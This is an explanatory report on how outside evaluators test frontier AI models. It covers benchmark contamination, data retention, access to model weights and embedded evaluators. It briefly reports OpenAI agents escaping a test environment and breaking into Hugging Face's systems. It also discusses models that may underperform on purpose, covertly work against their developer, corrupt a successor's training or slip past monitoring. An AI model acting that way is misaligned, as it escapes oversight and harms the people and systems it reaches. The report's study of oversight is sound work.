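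These experiments show that a gain of 10 to 20 points is possible, but they used open models, most of them small by current standards. They don't establish how much to subtract from a closed frontier model's score.

### The dispute over FrontierMath

FrontierMath shows why readers need to know who had access to the questions. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. The connection became public in December, when OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could read the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a planned set of 50, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote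 the problems hadn't known about the arrangement.

OpenAI said it had not used the FrontierMath problems to guide o3's development. After the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* appeared on the forum LessWrong, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu wrote that the two organisations had a verbal agreement not to use the material for training. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score was accurate. But he said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on the withheld problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

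OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for o3, but independent tests of the model it later released gave about 10%. The released model could have differed from the one in the announcement, or the first test could have used more computing power, so the gap doesn't prove that the first number was false or that OpenAI had trained on the problems.

Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose sponsorship publicly. It now gives the details alongside its results. Its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* states that OpenAI could read all 290 problems in the three easier tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. In the hardest tier, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20 entirely.

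This split allows a rough test for contamination. In the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. The second group has only 53 problems, so the difference has a margin of error of about 15 points and is consistent with either no contamination or a substantial amount. In the hardest tier, the model did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen, solving 55% of them and 25% of the rest. An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, solved 50% and 18% respectively, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. These results are evidence against a large advantage from access, unless the withheld problems are easier.

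Outsiders also have a harder time checking private questions for mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Scores from before and after the update may not be comparable, so a report should name the versions of both the benchmark and the model.

### What to ask the developer for

The table lists what a reader should request before relying on a score that the developer produced. The middle column assumes that the developer answers truthfully and completely.

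| Ask for | What the answer rules out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version, ideally with a hash of the weights | Confusion between variants with the same name | Customers may get another version |
| Full prompts, tools and scaffold | Hidden help, such as access to the solutions | The developer may have tuned the setup to this test |
| Sampling settings and limits on text or computing time | An unfair comparison with a model given a smaller budget | The developer may have chosen the settings after seeing results |
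| Number of attempts and how they were combined | A pass@2 score presented as a single attempt | There may be earlier runs that nobody mentioned |
| Every variant tested, with its score | A lucky winner presented as a typical result | Variants tested on similar questions may be missing |
| Benchmark version and any questions left out | Silent removal of questions the model failed | The remaining questions may contain errors |
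| All benchmarks run on this model | A list that contains only successes | The benchmarks may not cover what matters |
| Who could read the questions and solutions, and what a search of the training data found | Known access and exact copies in the training data | Reworded copies may remain |
| Raw transcripts with the grade for each answer | Counting errors, missing answers and bad grading | The developer may have discarded a worse run |

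A reader can use the transcripts to recount the correct answers and check that all 1,000 questions are there, then check whether the settings match those of any model in the comparison. The scores of the other variants show how much of the result could be luck. Suppose the reported model scored 70% and the other 26 variants averaged 67%, with no more spread than chance would produce. The reported model is probably no better than the rest, and 67% is the better estimate of its accuracy.

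Contamination comes last because there is no formula for it. If the questions had been on the internet for a year before training, the reader should treat 70% as a score on familiar material, and as weak evidence that the model could answer 65% of new questions of the same kind. If the developer declines one of the requests, the reader should assume that the corresponding problem may be present.

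### What partial remedies add

All these answers come from the developer, but some measures reduce how much a reader has to take on trust. In pre-registration, the developer publishes the model version, settings, number of attempts and scoring rule before the test. Readers can then see if the developer changes the plan to suit the result. However, a developer that already has the questions can run the test privately, pick the best variant and register that one. Pre-registration works best when the developer receives the questions only after publishing the plan.

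Outsiders can use published transcripts to find problems that the score doesn't show. On one SWE-bench task, GPT-5.2's reasoning included a software parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description didn't mention, along with the release that introduced it. OpenAI recognised this as a sign of contamination. But transcripts also reveal the questions, and future models may then be trained on them. As a compromise, Epoch publishes 12 FrontierMath problems with logs of the models' work on them, and keeps the rest private.

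An outside witness can watch the developer's staff start the run, confirm that every question goes in and copy the results as they come out. This makes it hard for the developer to drop answers or discard that run. The witness can't see whether the developer rehearsed the test beforehand or what was in the training data. The witness also can't tell from a screen which weights a remote server has loaded, and would need a separate way to check that.

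If the questions are public, anyone can repeat the test through the public API. The difference between two independent scores near 70% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a gap of less than 4 points could easily be chance. A gap as large as o3's would stand out and need explaining. The tester can also change settings, such as how randomly the model chooses words. When Schaeffer and colleagues increased this randomness in their small models, scores fell by a factor of up to 40 for heavily contaminated models and by a factor of about 2 for lightly contaminated ones. The contrast may not be as sharp in large models.

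Repeating the same questions doesn't remove contamination, because the model has already been trained on them. It also doesn't remove all the luck in choosing among 27 variants, since these particular questions may happen to suit the winner. New questions would address both problems, but an evaluator who sends them through the API reveals them to the developer.

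## Testing through the developer's API with private questions

Most outside evaluators accept exposing their questions to the developer. The evaluator writes the questions, sends them through the API and scores the replies, while the developer runs the model on its own computers. The score is more reliable than one the developer produces itself, because the developer can't drop questions the model answers badly, miscount the answers or publish only the best of several runs. But the evaluator must trust the developer not to keep the questions.

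### Where a question can be read and stored

The evaluator's program sends question 412 of the 1,000 over an encrypted connection, so nobody on the network between the evaluator and the developer can read it. The encryption ends when the request arrives. OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests sent to its dedicated US and European addresses, so a contractor handles the text too. Safety filters and the model then process the question in readable form. OpenAI's data policy lists several places where the text may remain afterwards.

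| Where the question may remain | By default | With zero data retention |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted cache on the machine that ran the model | Up to 24 hours | Up to 24 hours |
| Log for detecting abuse | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law or safety requires it | Log leaves out the text |
| Stored replies in the Responses service | At least 30 days | Not stored |
| Uploaded files, batch jobs and the "evals" service | Until the customer deletes them | Same as the default |

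Zero retention doesn't cover batch jobs or the evals service (last row), even though these are the convenient ways to run 1,000 questions. A careful evaluator would therefore send the questions one at a time.

OpenAI says that since March 2023 it has not trained on API data unless the customer opts in. A private question could still reach a later training run if someone at the evaluator's organisation had opted in, or if the developer made a mistake or broke its promise. Staff who review a flagged question might also write training examples that resemble it. A model with web search could copy the question into a search query.

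The API request contains the question, but the evaluator keeps the answer. To train on a leaked question, the developer would first have to solve it. This is easy for school mathematics but hard for research problems, though a stronger model may solve them later.

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, compare testing through an API with the SAT, the American university entrance test, and conclude that AI benchmarks need stricter secrecy than human exams. Human candidates remember little of what they read in the exam room, so a leak stays small, whereas an API test gives the developer an exact copy of every question each time.

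### What a zero-retention agreement rests on

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers who get its approval that it won't keep their prompts or the model's replies after processing a request. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw the option for a particular model and customer after written notice. It may then keep the text in encrypted logs or, when it needs to investigate severe risks, let staff read text that its classifiers flag.

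Developers have a serious reason to keep logs, because some misuse shows up only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it therefore required 30-day retention even for business customers who had zero retention on earlier models. By default, no employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged conversations, and a log that they can't alter records each access.

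Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Safety benchmarks on weapons or cyberattacks consist of the kind of questions that filters flag, so the most sensitive questions are the most likely to stay on the developer's computers.

ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, requires a zero-retention agreement from every company whose models it tests. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 under the new terms. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the company has since offered some customers zero retention on Fable 5 for a limited time, for their internal business applications. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, so the two organisations presumably agreed on terms.

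OpenAI and Anthropic are also trying to detect misuse without keeping the text themselves. OpenAI's system would send the company only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes storing the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Either approach would help an evaluator, but the developer would still receive the test questions in readable form.

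Under a zero-retention agreement, the evaluator therefore has to trust the developer's promise not to keep the questions, backed by contract and reputation. Reputation may be a stronger safeguard here than it was with test scores, because banks and hospitals rely on the same promise and a developer that broke it would risk losing them as customers. Reputation gives less protection against accidents, such as a misconfigured log that nobody notices.

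### Splitting the test and retiring questions

An evaluator can limit the damage from a leak by exposing only part of the test. ARC Prize publishes one set of tasks for practice. It tests commercial models on a second set, which it calls "semi-private" because the tasks pass through outside APIs and may leak over time. It reserves a third, private set for its competition and shares it with only a few trusted parties. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). ARC Prize doesn't test commercial models on the private set, so those tasks can't leak through the models' APIs, but the models' scores all come from the semi-private set.

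ARC Prize mainly guards against leaks by releasing a new version of the benchmark about once a year, so any leaked tasks soon stop mattering. It also turns off web search during tests. Because the tasks are replaced, scores from different years are no longer directly comparable.

ARC Prize also monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores. Developers can train on the public tasks, so if the gap narrows, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. But the gap is hard to interpret. In ARC-AGI-3, the public tasks are harder, so models normally score higher on the semi-private ones, and a leak would widen the gap. The gap also closes when a model solves nearly every task, and in November 2026 ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

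AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit consortium MLCommons, tests whether a chatbot resists harmful requests in 12 categories, from violent crime to medical advice, and grades it from Poor to Excellent (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). MLCommons had suppliers write more than twice as many prompts as it needed, then split them into a practice test and a hidden official test, which it runs itself. Each test now has 12,000 prompts per language.

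MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid anyone to publish results from the practice test. A developer may advertise only a grade that MLCommons has published, and must give the language, the benchmark version, the system tested and the date it looked up the result. These rules stop a developer from presenting a practice score as an official one, but the developer can still prepare for the official test, because the online practice test uses the same private grading models. A developer could learn what those models penalise without seeing an official prompt.

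The official prompts still reach the developer whenever the chatbot runs on the developer's servers. Google DeepMind (2026) has piloted a way to avoid this by putting AILuminate prompts and a Gemini model together inside sealed hardware.

Even when the questions are private, their format is public. Truong and colleagues favour this, because outsiders need to know what a test measures and how it is scored. But a developer can use a public format to build thousands of similar tasks and train on them. Claude Opus 5 set a record on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, after the format was public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor on Witness, another private set of puzzle games. It did well on a puzzle with familiar mechanics and worse than its predecessor on one that combined rules in an unusual way. Guanghan Ning,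 who built Witness, thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained on. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that broader gains in reasoning remain possible.

A marker string, or canary, is a long random code that the evaluator puts in every file of test questions. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove the files that contain it. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, it has almost certainly trained on one of those files. Failure to complete it proves little, because the model may have seen the code too rarely to memorise it, or somebody may have stripped it out. Markers are less suitable for API tests, because the evaluator would have to send the code with each question to mark it in the developer's logs, which would reveal the test.

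### Whether the evaluator would notice a leak

Suppose 10% of the 1,000 questions leak into the training data of a new model that would otherwise answer 70% correctly. If the model always gets the leaked questions right, its expected score is 0.10 × 100% + 0.90 × 70% = 73%.

The evaluator could look for a leak by comparing the model's score on 500 randomly chosen old questions with its score on 500 fresh questions of the same difficulty. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2.9 points, and a 10% leak would produce an average gap of about the same size. If the evaluator accepts a 5% false-alarm rate, it can attribute a gap to a leak only when the gap is at least about 4.8 points. This test would detect a 10% leak only about 27% of the time.

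The table repeats the calculation for leaks of other sizes. The last column gives the number of questions needed to catch the leak 80% of the time at the same false-alarm rate.

| Share of old questions leaked | Expected score on old questions | Chance of noticing with 500 old and 500 fresh | Questions of each kind needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71.5% | 13% | 11,400 |
| 10% | 73% | 27% | 2,800 |
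| 20% | 76% | 68% | 670 |
| 50% | 85% | Over 99% | 93 |

Halving the leak roughly quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it. The evaluator in the example has only 1,000 old questions, so chance variation in the old score limits how much writing more fresh ones can help. Even with unlimited fresh questions, the evaluator would catch a 10% leak only about two times in three.

At a score of 70%, the difference between scores on ARC-AGI-2's 120 semi-private tasks and on 120 unexposed ones would have a standard error of 5.9 points, so a 10% leak would be nearly undetectable. A benchmark of AILuminate's size could detect it easily if MLCommons kept a few thousand prompts that no developer had received.

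The fresh questions must also be as hard as the old ones. A set three points easier would hide the leak completely, and one three points harder would suggest a leak that never happened. The safest method is to write all the questions together and hold back a random part for later. The evaluator can also compare the difficulty of the two sets by giving both to an older model whose training ended before the first test. Each check uses up its fresh questions, since they go through the same API.

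### What evaluators get before release

The public version of a model may not show what the model can do. Anthropic's classifiers screened every prompt to Fable 5, and a flagged prompt sent through the API got a refusal. The tester could either count the refusal as a failure or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results from both methods for a set of graduate-level science questions used by Vals AI, a testing company. Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 56% when refusals counted as failures, so neither score measures Fable 5's own knowledge of science.

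Some evaluators therefore get a version without refusal training, or with the filters switched off. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* adds that visible reasoning helps evaluators distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that refuses or appears to underperform. Early checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training, give evaluators more time to prepare, but their scores don't describe the finished model. Early access doesn't always mean deeper access. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, tested Fable 5 before release with the fallback to Opus 4.8 turned on, and the older model answered about 8% of the tasks.

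Time is often the tightest limit. According to NPR, SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in five business days and reduced the scope of its assessment, but received only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the organization had time to run ARC-AGI-3 at only one of the model's reasoning settings.

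Four days may be enough to send 1,000 questions and count the answers, but they leave little time to investigate a surprising result, fix a fault in the test software or try other ways of getting the model to show a skill. A low score from a rushed test of dangerous capabilities is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same score after a month's work.

Evaluators also have limited information. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, says that repeating a developer's test may require a nearly identical model version and complete documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. It acknowledges that these conditions are often difficult to meet. It also describes developers as choosing when to bring in outside assessors and how deeply those assessors look.

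That control can influence evaluators even when the developer pays them no money. NPR reported that METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. METR takes no other payment from them and says it decides its own research methods. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

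To protect itself, ARC Prize publishes its results for an unreleased model within 30 days of the model's release, and no sponsor can delay them. The rule sets no deadline for a model that never comes out, so a developer could still have a version tested, dislike the score and release a different one.

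## Giving evaluators the weights or a desk inside the company

An evaluator that won't send its questions through the developer's API can ask for a copy of the model and run the test itself, but this puts the weights at risk. It can also ask for its staff to work at the developer's offices, where they can look into training, internal use and safety procedures, though this usually exposes the questions to the developer.

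### Holding a copy of the weights

In the running example, the developer would send the evaluator the 1 TB of weights and the inference code. The evaluator would load both onto its own machines, ask the 1,000 questions and count 700 correct answers. The questions would never reach the developer, so the evaluator could use them again on the next model. It could hash the weights itself and repeat any answer under the same settings. It could also fine-tune the model or study its activations without asking permission for each experiment.

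The hardware is expensive. An NVIDIA H100, a chip widely used to run AI models, has 80 GB of memory, so the evaluator would need at least 13 just to hold the weights.

According to Trask and colleagues, many evaluators get direct access to weights for work that needs it, such as studying activations, but these are mostly people with close ties to the developer, such as its own employees. The researchers know of no outside evaluator who received readable frontier weights to protect a benchmark, though weights can leave a developer's buildings for other reasons. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research site, for the laboratory's own research. This suggests that a developer will let weights leave if the host's security is strong enough. A government institute could also hold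 weights for testing without announcing it.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates the security risks of giving evaluators different kinds of access. It was written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. Google supported the project, which drew on 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers. A "high" rating means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to bring about without it. "Medium" means the access helps meaningfully, and "low" means it contributes little or indirectly. The table gives the ratings for four of the access types, with a dash where the paper gives none.

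| Risk | Sending queries | Reading weights and activations | Changing weights and activations | Access to the computers that run the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rebuilding the model from knowledge of its design | Low | Medium | – | Low |
| Tampering with the model | – | – | High | Medium |
| Bypassing the safeguards | High | Medium | High | Low |
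| Use of the model to cause harm | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Stolen login details | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Access that outlasts the audit | Medium | – | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change the weights the most dangerous kind of access overall, since an intruder could use it to plant a backdoor or remove safety controls. This risk is serious when the evaluator works on the copy of the model that the developer will later serve. An evaluator that fine-tunes its own copy can't affect the developer's customers, but a copy that no longer refuses harmful requests could leak.

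The ratings put reading activations on the developer's servers in the same category as reading the weights, so they don't show how much riskier a copy of the weights is than a supervised session. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some threats are hypothetical. Few of their real-world examples come from audits.

The leak of LLaMA is a close precedent for the risk of giving evaluators the weights. Meta gave the language model to approved outside researchers in February 2023 without adequately restricting what they could do with the files. Somebody then published the full model, including its weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and Meta had no way to recall it.

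Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models through an API, and later systematically probed METR's public-facing computers. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator with a frontier developer's weights would attract more determined attackers.

Hurel and colleagues recommend screening the evaluator's staff, hardware security keys, logs of every session, logins that expire automatically and a working environment that files can't leave. They also want developers to assess an evaluator's security before granting access, and contracts to require that the evaluator destroy sensitive data afterwards. That contract term is hard to enforce, because nobody can prove that no copy of a file remains. A small non-profit may struggle to pay for the other controls.

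### Whether the copy is the right model

The evaluator can show which file it tested, but it can't tell from the file whether it is the model customers use. A developer worried about a test of dangerous skills could send a version with those skills weakened. A hash published before the audit doesn't rule this out, because it could be the hash of the weakened version.

A genuine copy of the weights can also differ from the product. The developer may serve the weights in compressed form, and it usually adds safety filters, tools and a system prompt (standing instructions that users don't see). The evaluator therefore has to recreate the product's settings or report that it tested the bare model. It can compare the copy's answers with those of the public API, though small differences in hardware and settings make it hard to judge whether the two match.

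Giving the evaluator a copy of the weights also reverses who has to trust whom. The developer can't see the questions or watch the run, so it has to trust that the evaluator asked all 1,000 questions and scored the answers fairly. The evaluator can reduce the need for trust by committing to the questions and scoring rule before it receives the weights.

### Six days at OpenAI

Some audits concern events inside the company, which a copy of the weights doesn't record. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices.

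Goyal and colleagues call this the only outside investigation of the incident. Three researchers spent six days on it and worked from seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from their report.

Reuters reported that METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but needed three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. If the researchers had kept to the original timetable, they would have relied on less complete transcripts. Even with the fuller set, they couldn't rerun the main model in the same situation to test an explanation of its behavior.

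METR and Redwood also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, and OpenAI redacted non-public information. METR and Redwood said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing, stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they also said that some of their drafting and redaction decisions reflected a worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders after serious incidents. A contract can't remove that pressure while developers can choose whether to invite anyone.

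In a separate trial at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff.

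METR and Redwood found several vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. They had agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and they couldn't disclose the redactions. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether OpenAI had removed anything. The trial helped OpenAI improve its monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

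### The promise of embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on frontier developers to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise.

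Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main arguments for placing evaluators inside the company. Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the developer may have been using the model internally for a long time, and a misaligned model could already have done damage, for example by trying to corrupt its successor's training. The risk also depends on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place it runs, and an evaluator can't inspect those through an API. Apollo tests models for covert misbehaviour and was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the outcome. Its point about timing is still sound, because the Hugging Face incident began in an internal test.

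Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff for that role and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to step aside.

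The objection about authority is more serious because an evaluator could hire staff and change offices, but only a law could give it a right to stay. METR's ties don't show that its findings are wrong, but they are a good reason to want more than one evaluator.

### Accenture, money and conflicts of interest

Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. The two companies had already announced a joint business group in December 2025, so Accenture has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the company it evaluates. When Anthropic announced the arrangement, it was still working out what Faculty could see and how Faculty would report.

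A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Reuters describes what appears to be the same letter, signed by more than 200 researchers, including neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories also call for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic seems to be the kind of relationship they warn against.

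Evaluators can fund their work with donations instead of the developer's money. METR doesn't charge for its evaluations and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but it still depends on the companies for access.

### Who controls the report

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

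The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having their own staff observe the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Trade secrets are hard to separate from evidence about risk. For instance, how a developer trained a model may be both commercially valuable and the best explanation of the model's behaviour.

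Anthropic replied that Reuters' description didn't fit all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Under these terms, the companies could still have a good deal of control over reports, particularly an evaluator's first.

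On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff have office space, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and safety practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover.

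News reports differ on the restrictions METR faces. According to NDTV, METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says Anthropic may redact customer data, privileged information and certain architecture details from METR's reports. An evaluator can take into account a document it has seen even if it can't quote from it, so an agreement should state whether information is withheld from the evaluator or only redacted from its reports.

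METR's terms are the most generous of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. In the first tier, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. In the second, the evaluator receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it may challenge publicly. The third adds employee-like access. NDTV reported that SecureBio has started in the first tier by checking the claims about chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

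### What redaction can cost

In November, METR published the results of an earlier project at Anthropic, separate from the embedded arrangement. It had analysed about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees to find out whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

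Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing more detailed estimates, the analysis of possible bottlenecks, and some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

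McCandlish's second reason is a real safety concern, but an outside reader can't judge how far it justified the redactions. The reader has to trust METR that the hidden evidence supports a doubling, which is better than having only Anthropic's word.

### OpenAI's agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. It said that they would receive "deep access" and linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collected the terms:

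- **Apollo Research** will send six people for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour. METR had proposed a broader survey.
- Transluce has six weeks to review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
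- Goodfire will study the internals of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has the most published detail. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The table compares Apollo's terms with METR's at Anthropic.

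| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about whether models work against OpenAI and whether it would notice |
| Access | Roughly that of the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, code, training data and monitoring records |
| What the company may redact | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
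| What the evaluator may say about redactions | It can question them publicly | It can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. It can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. An employee could therefore tell Apollo about a problem that appears in no document, but Apollo couldn't publish the account.

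Critics said that this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees at all (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, carried by Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

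OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, who had been its technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. According to thezvi, the stated reason was improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more cautious with evaluators.

The first job on Amodei's list is to check whether a company follows its own safety practices and commitments. As thezvi points out, none of the four organisations will do this under their agreements with OpenAI. Their work may still be valuable, since the questions about covert behaviour are important and OpenAI could have kept outsiders away. However, a favourable report from Apollo would support only the claims Apollo examined, for the models and dates in its agreement.

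### Terms to settle before starting

An evaluator has the most bargaining power before it signs, when the developer still wants to announce its participation. The table lists what to agree on at that stage.

| Term | What to put in the agreement | A case that shows why |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The claims to test, the models and dates covered, and a right to follow up unexpected findings | The Hugging Face investigators had seven agreed questions |
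| Access | Named systems, records and staff; permission to query the models concerned; delivery dates; a procedure for reporting gaps | Fuller transcripts arrived only on the investigators' last visit |
| Funding | Who pays, and a promise that payment doesn't depend on the findings; disclosure of shareholdings and other business | Accenture is both Anthropic's business partner and its paid evaluator |
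| Redaction | A closed list of grounds, a deadline, and a right to mark each redaction and explain its effect | METR and Redwood couldn't disclose redactions after the July trial |
| Publication | The evaluator controls the conclusions, wording and date, with no veto for the developer | Evaluators in Anthropic's first tier need approval to publish |

The scope should include a date for discussing an extension, because six days may be too few. If the developer can't provide a record or won't permit an experiment, the evaluator should be free to say so in its report.

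If a ban on working for competitors covered whole organisations, METR couldn't have agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, as it does now. A ban that applied to individual staff for a limited period would protect trade secrets without forcing a small field of evaluators to split up among the companies.

The right to comment on a draft is reasonable, since a developer can correct factual errors and spot information that would help an attacker. A right to edit goes further, as in METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, where Anthropic could review and edit the summary and METR approved the final text. An evaluator who accepts such an arrangement can record the developer's changes and describe the important ones in the report.

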